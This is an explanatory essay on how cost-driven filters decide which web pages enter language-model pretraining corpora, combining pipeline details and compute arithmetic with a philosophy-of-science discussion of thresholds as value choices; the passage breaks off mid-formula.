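# How cost-saving data filters shape what AI systems know

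## How web text becomes training data, and where filters save money

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a pretraining corpus, the text a model learns from before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. Current corpora contain trillions of tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Most of the text comes from the public web. Developers pass the raw pages through a series of filters, automatic steps that remove documents or parts of them, and these exclude most of the public web from the corpus.

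The Allen Institute for AI began with 252.6 billion web documents when it built its open model Olmo 3. About 3.15 billion of them, or one in eighty, supplied text to the final training mix, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). At a minute per document, one person reading day and night would need about 480,000 years to sort the original collection. Developers therefore use software, which has to be cheap to run on hundreds of billions of documents.

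### One blog post on its way into a corpus

Suppose a retired bus driver writes a 600-word blog post about the local church choir. Half is narrative in standard English. The other half is dialogue in the neighbourhood's dialect, set out in short lines, with one swear word. The steps below are in a typical order, though developers do rearrange them.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, first has to find the post. Most open corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away its copies of web pages. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The crawler cannot visit every page, so it visits addresses in order of priority, which Common Crawl sets partly by harmonic centrality. To calculate a site's score, Common Crawl takes every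 other site on a map of the web, divides one by the number of links between the two sites, and adds up the results. A blog many clicks away from well-connected sites scores low, and the crawler may never reach it.

The crawler also obeys robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit. The blog's owner may never have touched that file, but Search Engine Journal reports that domains created after July 2025 on Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, block AI crawlers unless someone switches the block off. It also reports that Common Crawl's crawler never runs JavaScript, so if a script loads the post into the page, the saved copy lacks the text. Common Crawl (2026) notes that it cuts off files at 5 MiB, but 600 words come nowhere near that limit. Stephen Burns of Common Crawl overstates the effect a little when he says, "If you are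 not in the crawl, you are not in the model," because some developers have other sources. Reflection, which released the freely downloadable model Beam in November 2026, also used pages from third-party providers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Text extraction then turns the saved HTML into plain text and removes menus, adverts and footers. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made plain-text version, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, found that this version kept too much menu text and that a more expensive extraction from the raw HTML produced better models. Extraction tools also differ in how they pick out a page's main text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that running three tools over the same raw pages, then applying the same filters, left a different set of pages for each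 tool.

Pipelines usually check the web address early too, because the check costs almost nothing. If the blog's host is on a blocklist of spam, malware or adult sites, the pipeline discards the post before processing any of its text.

Language identification gives the post a probable language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The usual tools look at short sequences of characters. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) call neural tools "too slow and expensive to run at a large scale" in *FineWeb2*, a follow-up to FineWeb for languages other than English. The original FineWeb keeps only documents with an English score of at least 0.65. Dialect spellings contain character sequences that are rarer in standard English, so the choir post might score 0.6 and be dropped, while the same story in standard English would pass. If a tool has no label for a language variety, text in that variety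 is lost or filed under another language.

That cut-off is adjustable. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set it separately for each language, at one standard deviation below the median confidence score but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. For Swahili, a cut-off of around 0.3 gave the best models, and even that removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili.

Hand-written rules come next. FineWeb's own rules remove a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if duplicated lines hold 10% or more of its characters, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The last rule can remove a post that is half dialogue. At five words to a line, 300 words of dialogue make 60 short lines, while 300 words of narrative make perhaps six long ones, because a whole paragraph counts as one line. More than 90% of the post's lines are then short.

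A single swear word is enough to exclude a page under some filters but not others. C4, an influential corpus that Google built in 2019, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of "bad words". *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes building a small German model with a filter that removes a document only if more than 0.5% of its words are profane, so a 600-word post can contain three. The filter also requires a minimum share of stop words, the most common small words of a language. Dialect spellings that are not on the stop-word list do not count towards that share.

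Exact deduplication removes identical copies by computing a short fingerprint of each text and deleting all but one of those that match. Fuzzy deduplication compares overlapping word sequences, so it also catches near-copies. If a local news site reprinted the choir story, only one version stays, and it may not be the author's. The FineWeb developers kept one at random, while the Olmo 3 developers kept the most recently crawled near-copy. Olmo 3's deduplication as a whole cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

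A quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, then filters what remains. The developer trains it on a reference set of "good" text and drops documents that score below a chosen threshold. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on corpus building better known as DCLM, uses a percentile as the threshold. Whether the choir post stays therefore depends on how its score compares with the rest of the pool, and the same post could pass one year and fail the next.

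Even if the bus driver's post scores well, a model may train on it once, twice or not at all, because developers sample from the pages that survive filtering. The Olmo 3 team sorted its surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, 480 bins in all, and drew from them at different rates. Reflection kept the top nine of 20 tiers of English web text and repeated the best of it about twice.

### Three families of quality filter

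Hand-written rules are the oldest and cheapest kind of filter. They measure the form of a text (length, punctuation, repetition, forbidden words), and anyone who has the code can work out exactly why a page was removed. But they let through well-formatted pages with no useful content. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another corpus-building pipeline, notes that removing such pages typically takes a trained model.

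The next family relies on word statistics, and fastText is its workhorse. This free program assigns a list of numbers to each word and each short word sequence, averages those lists over the whole document, and converts the average into a probability that the document belongs with the reference set. Beyond the short sequences, word order plays no part. An older relative is the perplexity filter, which uses a simple language model built from counts of word sequences in, say, Wikipedia. For a text of N words,

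perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | preceding words) ).

If the simple model gives each word a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. Text that resembles Wikipedia gets a low perplexity, and the filter drops pages whose perplexity is too high. In his Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, William Held, who contributed to Meta's Llama models, puts perplexity filters in one category and all classifiers in another, whatever kind of model they use. Grouping filters by the kind of model is more useful for comparing their costs.

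The remaining family is small neural models, which process words in context and so can separate pages that use the same vocabulary in different ways. Developers usually get training examples for them through distillation, which means training a small, cheap model to imitate the judgements of a large, expensive one. Gold and colleagues had a model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) rate 1.4 million documents for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained a small scorer on those ratings and ran it over the whole corpus. Distillation can also produce a word-statistics model. The Olmo 3 team, for example, had a neural model that sorted pages by topic, and distilled it into fastText for speed.

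Reflection trained two filters, a cheaper fastText model and a small classifier of its own design, on labels from the same large judge model. Given one page that the judge would keep and one that it would reject, the fastText model ranks the right one higher about 85% of the time and the in-house classifier about 95%. DCLM's published fastText filter manages about 60%, where random guessing would get 50%. The examples a filter learns from therefore seem to matter more than the type of model. However, the test uses Reflection's own judge as the standard, which is bound to favor filters trained on that judge's labels.

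### What the cheap tools save

A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of running a model at 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. Training costs about 6, because the step that corrects the parameters takes roughly twice as much work as the run itself. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, that gives:

| Job | Parameters | Operations per parameter per token | Total operations |
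|---|---|---|---|
| Score every token with a large model | 70 billion | 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Train a mid-sized model on every token | 7 billion | 6 | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Score every token with a small classifier | 110 million | 2 | 3.3 × 10²¹ |

Scoring the corpus with the large model would cost more than three times as much as the training run it was meant to help. The small classifier costs about 1/640 as much as the large model, or half a percent of the cost of the training run. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 hours on H100 chips, a type of AI processor, to score FineWeb with a classifier of about the same size. At 640 times that, the large model would need roughly 3.8 million hours. Gold and colleagues had 55,000 H100 hours for their model.

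Filters based on word statistics cost even less to run. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports a time of 1,000 hours for the same 15 trillion tokens on one machine with 80 ordinary processors and no AI chips. In tests for *Luxical* (2025), a fastText pipeline processed 19.0 MiB of text per second, compared with 1.6 for FineWeb's neural scorer, and models trained on the two selections were about equally accurate on the benchmarks tested.

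Even for the biggest developers, which train far larger models, a 70-billion-parameter judge would usually take a lot of compute relative to training, because a filter has to process the pool before it is cut. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reflection's main web pool held 111 trillion tokens before fuzzy deduplication. A 70-billion-parameter judge would need 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to score that pool, nearly five times as many as the training run. Scoring only the 19.5 trillion tokens left after deduplication and rules would still take about four-fifths as many operations as the training run.

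The order of the steps further lowers the cost of filtering itself. Gold and colleagues ran their rules early so that later steps would not process text that would be removed anyway, and cut 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion before any quality model ran. *CORTEX* (2026) describes the same approach within language identification, where a very fast check removes the obvious misfits and a more careful one examines the rest.

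Lower training cost is a separate saving, though people often confuse the two. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of tokens. The filter behind the educational version of FineWeb cuts 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, which reduces one training pass of the 7-billion-parameter model from 6.3 × 10²³ operations to about 5.5 × 10²². To save more computation than it uses, a filter that removes a share r of the text must have fewer than 3r times as many parameters as the model being trained. For a 7-billion-parameter model and an r of 0.9, the limit is about 19 billion parameters.

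Developers often use this saving to train a better model for the same money. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were distinct, because the rest were repeats of text it rated highly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, a model trained on the educational version of FineWeb reached 33.6% after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next-best open corpus needed 300 billion tokens to match that score.

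None of these operation counts include staff time. Writing a separate set of rules for each of a thousand languages "does not scale", as Penedo and colleagues say of FineWeb2, so they set the thresholds from each language's statistics. Developers also use a large model's ratings in place of human annotators. DCLM's fastText filter uses ordinary web pages as its "bad" examples, so people only have to choose the good ones. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) treats even that choice as a burden and proposes a method that avoids it. A developer could save a lot of staff time with a filter that is expensive to run, or spend weeks tuning a rule that is very cheap to run.

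Developers also filter for quality, safety and legal reasons. Unfiltered web text makes models worse, and Penedo and colleagues measured an improvement from each main stage of FineWeb's filtering. For safety, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports adding a neural classifier for sensitive content, at an extra cost on top of the quality checks. For legal reasons, Reflection removed computer code with restrictive licences, and Gold and colleagues replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers and bank details with placeholders. If the choir post passed the filters with a phone number for rehearsals, the placeholder would let the model learn about the choir without learning the number.

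## When a filter setting is a value choice

A slightly lower cut-off in FineWeb's language filter would keep the choir post, but it would also let in more pages that are not really English. Any cut-off removes some good pages and keeps some bad ones, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. In the 1950s, philosophers of science were arguing about whether a scientist can settle this trade-off on the evidence alone.

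### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner found the same judgement in everyday statistics, where a scientist who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable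 chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Another philosopher, Carl Hempel, later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found this risk much earlier in research, when scientists pick a method, classify their data or discard some of it as unreliable. One of her cases is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different counts. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree and took majority votes. Calling every borderline slide healthy could make dioxin look safer than it is and put the public at risk, while calling them all cancerous could burden industry with needless regulation. The 1990 count led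 Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

A more accurate test reduces both kinds of error, but Douglas notes that a single study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. Developers often cannot afford the most accurate filter either. Douglas also observes that researchers usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from a software package. A developer who copies a cut-off from an earlier corpus likewise adopts someone else's balance between the two errors.

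### Reporting scores and leaving the choice to others

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. A single decision to accept or reject the batch would then suit only the vet or only the physician, whereas both can use the probability.

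Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 0.98 means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he counted the objection among several difficulties that "may be fatal" to his own view.

Jeffrey's advice partly works for filtering. A corpus builder can publish the raw pool and the means of scoring it, and let whoever trains a model decide what to cut. The DCLM project released a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text along with its filter code. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, could therefore sample that pool and compare five filters with no filter.

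Eventually, though, somebody trains a model, and each page is either in the training text or not. A team can draw pages at different rates, as the Olmo 3 team did, but it still has to set those rates. People who use the finished chatbot cannot apply their own threshold to pages it never learned from. Blocklists and hand-written rules also remove many pages before the classifier runs, so those pages have no score to report. Jeffrey himself granted that in industrial quality control the action is usually clear from the context, and a web filter is a form of quality control.

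His vaccine example even counts against using one threshold for everything. A general-purpose chatbot serves chemists, novelists and perhaps organists, and each would lose something different when a page is filtered out, so no single threshold can suit them all.

### The threshold rule

Jeffrey used the Bayes criterion, a standard rule for rational decisions, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. Applied to filtering, it gives a formula for the threshold. Let p be the probability that a page is good, a the loss from keeping a bad page, and b the loss from dropping a good one. Correct decisions have zero loss.

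- Expected cost of keeping the page: (1 − p) × a
- Expected cost of dropping the page: p × b

Keeping is better when (1 − p) × a < p × b. Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + b), so the developer should keep the page when

p > a / (a + b).

If keeping a bad page does as much harm as losing a good one, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9, and if it does one-ninth as much, the threshold is 0.1.

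A classifier can supply only p. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 70% of the pages scored at 0.7 are good, its scores contain no information about a or b, which depend on what the model is for and whose losses the developer counts. Losing the choir post would hardly matter to a company building a coding assistant, but it may have been the only source for someone who later asks a chatbot about the choir. How much a lost page matters also depends on what else is in the corpus, since the ten-thousandth recipe for banana bread is easier to spare than the only account of a village. A developer who applies one threshold to the whole corpus assumes the same ratio of a to b for every page.

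In practice, many quality classifiers do not supply p either. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analysed the common type that learns to tell a reference set from ordinary web pages. At its best, such a classifier gives page x the score

s(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + W(x)),

where R(x) is how common pages like x are in the reference set and W(x) is how common they are in the web pool. A high score means that the page is typical of the reference set and unusual for the web, which is different from being good. In one of their tests the reference texts happened to be short, and the classifier picked up shortness as a sign of quality. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also used shorter texts as the ordinary web examples. So a developer who cuts at a score of 0.5 has not thereby treated the two mistakes as equally bad.

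Suppose every page kept, good or bad, also costs c in storage and computation. The threshold becomes (a + c) / (a + b). When the budget shrinks, c rises, and the developer drops more good pages even though its judgment of a and b hasn't changed. Developers who keep a fixed top share of the pool, as DCLM's did, make this trade-off without having to estimate a, b or c.

### One threshold, two groups of writers

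If a filter's mistakes fell evenly on all writers, a stricter threshold would shrink the corpus without changing its make-up. Douglas discusses the same condition for the rat liver slides. Misjudged slides would roughly cancel out if they were spread evenly over dosed and undosed rats, but most of the borderline slides came from rats on higher doses.

Suppose people on a country's coast and people in its hills write the same number of equally useful pages, but the reference set comes mostly from the coast. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 for coastal pages and −0.5 for hill pages. If the filter keeps pages that score above a threshold t, it keeps a share 1 − Φ(t) of the coastal pages and 1 − Φ(t + 0.5) of the hill pages, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

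| Coastal pages kept | Hill pages kept | Hill pages kept for every 100 coastal pages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 87 |
| 50% | 31% | 62 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 37 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 24 |

A developer who moves from the 50% row to the 10% row to save money unintentionally cuts the hills' presence relative to the coast from 62 to 37 per hundred. A bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end, so the same half-point shift has a larger proportional effect at a high threshold. The difference in percentage points falls from 19 to about 6, so a developer who tracked only that figure would think the filter had become fairer.

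The threshold rule lets us express the shift as a difference in how pages are valued. Suppose the scores are log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that many classifiers use internally. The rule then keeps a page when its score exceeds ln(a / b). Scoring every hill page 0.5 too low has the same effect as valuing a good hill page only e^(−0.5), or about 61%, as much as a good coastal page, a policy that few developers would adopt if someone proposed it.

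All this assumes that the pages are equally useful. If hill pages were less useful for the model's purpose, some of the gap would be justified. To find out, the developer would need a measure of usefulness that does not come from the classifier. Audits have found gaps between dialects in real filters, so developers can now foresee the problem. One remedy is to lower the threshold for hill pages by 0.5, much as FineWeb2 uses a separate language-identification cut-off for each language. But then the developer has to know which pages come from the hills, and software that guesses this will make mistakes.

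### The case for letting benchmarks decide

A developer could fairly answer that some selection is unavoidable, because nobody can train on everything, and that unfiltered text is biased too. Crawlers already favour well-connected sites. In the raw text that Mohri and his co-authors sampled, 28.2% of the tokens passed an English filter and 45.3% passed a check for excessive repetition. The most prolific publishers, including spammers, take up the most space in such a corpus.

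The developer also doesn't have to guess a and b, the weights given to the two filtering mistakes. It can train small models on data filtered at several thresholds, test them all the same way and choose the threshold that produces the best model. The results reflect both mistakes, because a model performs worse when it learns from junk and when it misses good text. Outsiders can also check test scores more easily than a developer's judgment of what makes good prose.

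*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) takes this approach further by ranking web pages by their similarity to example questions from ten standard benchmarks. Models trained on the selected pages needed about a fifth of the computation to match models trained on unfiltered text. When the pages were ranked by 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat models trained with the usual filters on the standard ten. This is good evidence that selecting for tests can build general ability.

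The same experiments show how much results depend on the choice of tests. Models tuned to the ten standard tests came third on the other 39, averaging 44.2, behind models tuned to those 39 (46.4) and DCLM's filter (46.3). Selecting pages for HellaSwag alone, a test of common sense about everyday situations, produced a model that scored 28.7% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gets 25%. Selecting for MMLU raised that score to 53.0% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 61.5% to 50.8%. Three selection methods had only 19% of their top picks in common. Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that "quality is not a universal property" after likewise finding no reference set that was best for every task.

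Developers can therefore use benchmarks to find the threshold that best serves the abilities tested, which works much better than guessing. But if no question touches on the hill villages or their dialect, a developer can drop every hill page without lowering its benchmark score, which amounts to setting b at zero for those pages. Developers can add questions that would detect this loss, but they can't use a benchmark to decide whether to care about it.

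### The best threshold depends on the training budget

Even when the tests stay the same, the best threshold for one model can be wrong for another. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions fitted their images best. When training ran through 128 million examples, counting repeats, average accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filtered set than with the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million examples, the whole pool did better. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair more than 30 times.

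Their explanation is that an example teaches a model less each time it comes round. They describe the decline with a half-life:

u(k) = u(0) × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where u(k) is the usefulness of an example that the model has already seen k times, and τ is the number of repeats that halves it. After four passes, the best tenth of the pool was worth less than a first look at the fourth-best tenth. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, keeping the top 10% was best for training runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% after that.

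Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar shift for text, even without repetition. The best share to keep rose from 3% for a training run of 10²⁰ operations to 30% for one of 10²³. They fitted the formula

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of training operations, so a budget 16 times larger doubles the share worth keeping. In the coast-and-hills example, a filter that keeps 3% of coastal pages keeps 0.9% of hill pages, while one that keeps 30% keeps 15%. Relative to the coast, the hills do almost twice as well under the larger budget. Two developers could both pick the best threshold for their budgets, and the poorer one would still end up with the narrower range of writers.

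Strict filtering can, however, remain worthwhile at larger budgets. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for ten passes on DCLM's strict selection beat models trained for one pass on the pool it came from, which was ten times larger. To make repetition work, they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and limits the damage from repeated data. They still expect heavy repetition to lose its advantage when data is much scarcer than computation. Nait Saada and colleagues saw no clear trend in the best threshold once they allowed for noise, and they suspect that Mizrahi's team found one because it extrapolated.

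Mohri and his co-authors go furthest in the other direction. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with no filter than with any of the five filters tested. The researchers scored the models on how well they predicted text from three English collections, two filtered and one machine-written, so the test if anything favoured the filters. For the full 240-trillion-token pool, they project that training on unfiltered data will beat filtering with a standard set of rules at around 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. That projection extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used at most 10 billion tokens, and for now they still expect filters to help whenever computation is limited.

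The direction of the trend is still plausible, and it means that the same page can fail the filter for a small model but belong in the corpus of a large one. A developer who reuses an old cut-off may therefore be using a setting chosen for an old budget.

### What makes a choice unexamined

Few people would want an ethics review for every line of filter code. Douglas exempts decisions where a mistake is very unlikely or could not affect anyone outside the research. Deleting exact copies of a malware page probably qualifies. Her argument applies where a developer can foresee that mistakes will harm someone. Rudner thought that scientists who made such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" left part of their method out of control, and Goyal and colleagues describe data curation today as "surprisingly ad-hoc".

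We can check whether a filter setting has been examined by looking for alternatives that were considered, measurements of its effects, and someone responsible for it. A setting that lacks one of these is unexamined in that respect, and a setting that lacks all three is clearly unexamined.

A developer has considered alternatives only if they compared the setting with at least one other, and ideally with no filter, and can explain their choice. Copying a default does not count. Penedo and colleagues met this condition for Swahili by choosing the language cut-off that gave the best models.

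The measurements have to show who is affected, and a total is not enough. We can't tell from the total share of Swahili text that the cut-off removed whether the lost pages were mislabelled junk or written by people who mix Swahili with English. For the coast and the hills, the developer would need to know the share of each group's pages that survived the filter, and would need an independent check of the lost pages' quality.

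An owner is a named person or team with the authority to change the setting and the duty to review it when the budget, the tests or the model's purpose changes. Without an owner, a threshold chosen for a 10²⁰-operation experiment can easily remain in place for a training run a thousand times larger.

A choice can meet all three criteria and still be a bad one, and an unexamined setting may do no harm. Suppose a developer compared several thresholds, measured what the hill writers would lose, and had a named manager accept that loss to save money. The decision would have been examined, but the hill writers might well call it unfair, and they would have figures to support their case.

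## What developers' reports and interviews say about why filters were chosen

Cost shaped how developers built their filters, but they seldom gave it as the reason for a particular threshold. In the reports on FineWeb, DCLM, Olmo 3, Beam and the German model by Gold and colleagues, developers mostly chose thresholds based on benchmark scores. They took many other settings from earlier corpora, and for some they gave no reason. The quality classifiers of FineWeb and DCLM deserve close attention because other developers have reused both recipes.

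### FineWeb-Edu: a small model that imitates a large one

To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 pages at random from one Common Crawl snapshot. They gave these to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and told it to add up points for each page:

- one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts
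- another if the page deals with educational matters, but superficially or in a muddled way
- a third if it suits classroom use and introduces ideas from the school curriculum
- a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial at grade-school level
- a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching at that level and contains nothing complex or off the subject.

The team tried several prompts and found that adding up points worked best. They aimed the prompt at school level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers, so their reason for the wording had nothing to do with cost. But they replaced one bias with another, because a page now scores well if a schoolteacher could use it. The choir post might earn a point for its local history, but it seems unlikely to earn a third.

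Cost explains the next step. At 1,000 tokens a page, Llama read about 460 million tokens, or one for every 33,000 in FineWeb. To cover the rest, the team took an existing model of about 110 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. They left that model as it was and fitted a weighted sum on top of it:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

choosing b and the weights so that the scores came as close as possible to Llama's on 410,000 of the pages. The program then rounds each score to a whole number from 0 to 5.

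The team tested the small model on the other 50,000 pages. With a cutoff score of 3 for keeping a page, it reached an F1 of 82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the pages it kept that Llama would also have kept, and recall, the share of the pages Llama would have kept that it also kept. If precision and recall were equal, the small model missed 18% of the pages Llama would have kept. The team treated Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the figure doesn't measure how well either model would agree with a teacher.

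Penedo and colleagues say they chose the threshold of 3 for its benchmark performance. They trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens at several thresholds, and 3 gave the best balance between knowledge and reasoning tests and others such as HellaSwag. In a longer run, the filter raised the score on ARC from 46% to 57%. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, so it tests much the same kind of knowledge that the prompt rewards. They also chose the threshold from a small experiment, and the best threshold can change with the training budget.

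The FineWeb team used 6,000 H100 hours to run the classifier and about 80,000 H100 hours on the 70-odd test models for the whole project. At $2 an hour, the price *Olmo 3* uses, running the filter would cost $12,000 and finding out which filters worked would cost about $160,000. A team that wanted only to save money would have skipped most of those tests.

### DCLM: a filter that looks for good answers

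The DCLM team trained its fastText classifier on 400,000 documents, half of them "good" and half ordinary web pages, according to *DataComp-LM*. Of the good examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, most of them machine-written. The other 100,000 came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, and used the pair only if the question had at least three comments and the answer had a score of 5 or more.

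The team wanted examples that were well written, covered many topics and took the form of questions or instructions with answers. It then compared this reference set with more conventional ones by training 7-billion-parameter models on the pages each filter selected. The core score below is an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Reference set | Share of pages kept | Core score | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
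|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

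The evidence for the reference set is strong, because it scored best on every measure. The evidence for keeping only 10% of pages is less consistent. Keeping 10% was clearly better than keeping 15% on the core tasks and MMLU, but the two were level over all 53 tasks. A developer who went by the full set of tasks could have kept 50% more pages with no measurable loss. The team notes that it could not repeat its runs often enough to know how much the scores vary by chance.

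The team also had sixteen AI students and professors judge 499 pages, with a list of the benchmark tasks for reference. Their instructions used a recipe for five-spice noodles as an example of a good page. One of the bad examples was a church's prayer-line page, mostly phone numbers and names. On average, any two judges agreed 71% of the time. When the team compared filters, agreement with the judges did not predict how well the trained models would do, and the team chose by benchmark results instead. In smaller tests, the filter that agreed most with the judges, which asks a chat model whether each page is useful, led to a core score of about 28.5, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31.

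That chat-model filter was also expensive, which the team gives as a reason for not testing it on a larger scale. It had already performed worse than fastText, so we can't tell whether cost alone would have ruled it out. The whole project used about 1.2 million H100 hours, or $2.4 million at the same price, close to the $2.75 million that *Olmo 3* gives for training its largest model.

### Which decisions cost explains

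The table sorts other decisions in the five reports by the reason the developers gave.

| Report | Decision | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | Look for near-copies with 112 fingerprints per page, where an earlier corpus used 9,000 | Saves computation and storage | Cost |
| Penedo and colleagues | Keep pages with an English score of at least 0.65 | A starting point from an earlier corpus | Habit |
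| *DataComp-LM* | Extract text with Resiliparse | Similar scores to a rival tool, eight times the speed | Score, then cost |
| Gold and colleagues | Apply rules before any classifier | Rules are cheaper to run | Cost |
| Gold and colleagues | Drop pages with more than 0.5% profane words | Reduces problematic content but spares isolated swear words; no reason for the figure | Safety |
| *Olmo 3* | Add chatbot conversations to DCLM's reference set | None | None |
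| *Olmo 3* | Remove PDFs such as bank statements | People did not mean them for the public | Privacy |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Skip PDFs of many thousands of pages | Usually poor, and a waste of computation | Quality and cost |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Remove code with restrictive licences | None, though legal risk is the likely one | None |

Developers who mention cost mostly use it to explain which tool they chose and when they ran it. Cost could also decide between tools with similar scores, as it did with Resiliparse. These decisions still affect which pages are kept. With 112 fingerprints, two pages that are 75% alike have a 77% chance of counting as copies, so whether some pages are removed depends partly on chance. Penedo and colleagues accepted that uncertainty in exchange for the savings.

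The FineWeb team also rejected a rule from C4, Google's 2019 corpus, that keeps only lines ending in punctuation. The rule improved HellaSwag scores more than any other C4 rule, but it removed around 30% of all tokens, which the team considered excessive. They replaced it with a milder rule that drops a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens.

Gold and colleagues are the most open about money, saying they designed the filtering steps and their order to save computing resources. They borrowed the FineWeb-Edu method, including its 0-to-5 scale and embedding model, but tested the threshold again on German text. Pages scoring 2 or more gave better models than pages scoring 1 or more, and raising the threshold to 3 brought no further gain, so they set it at 2. They also had a language model rewrite pages that scored just below the threshold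 in the style of a textbook or blog. The rewriting shortened 84 billion tokens to 73 billion, and they think it probably removed colloquial passages as well as repetition.

Reflection, the developer of Beam, made cost part of the score itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* judges each change to the data by its compute efficiency:

compute efficiency = operations the old recipe would need for the same result ÷ operations the new recipe used.

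Reflection compared filters by how much computation a model needed to predict set-aside code and web text equally well. Its own classifier had an efficiency of 1.35 against DCLM's on general web text, meaning that it achieved with 100 units of computation what DCLM's would achieve with 135. Reflection generally ignored differences of less than 5%, because chance could produce them. Since this measure combines quality and cost, it makes little sense to ask which of the two a developer chose a filter for.

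For its hand-written rules, Reflection used a second formula. A large model rated sample pages from 0 to 4, and each rule's efficiency was

e = (average rating of the text kept − average rating of the whole pool) ÷ share of the text removed.

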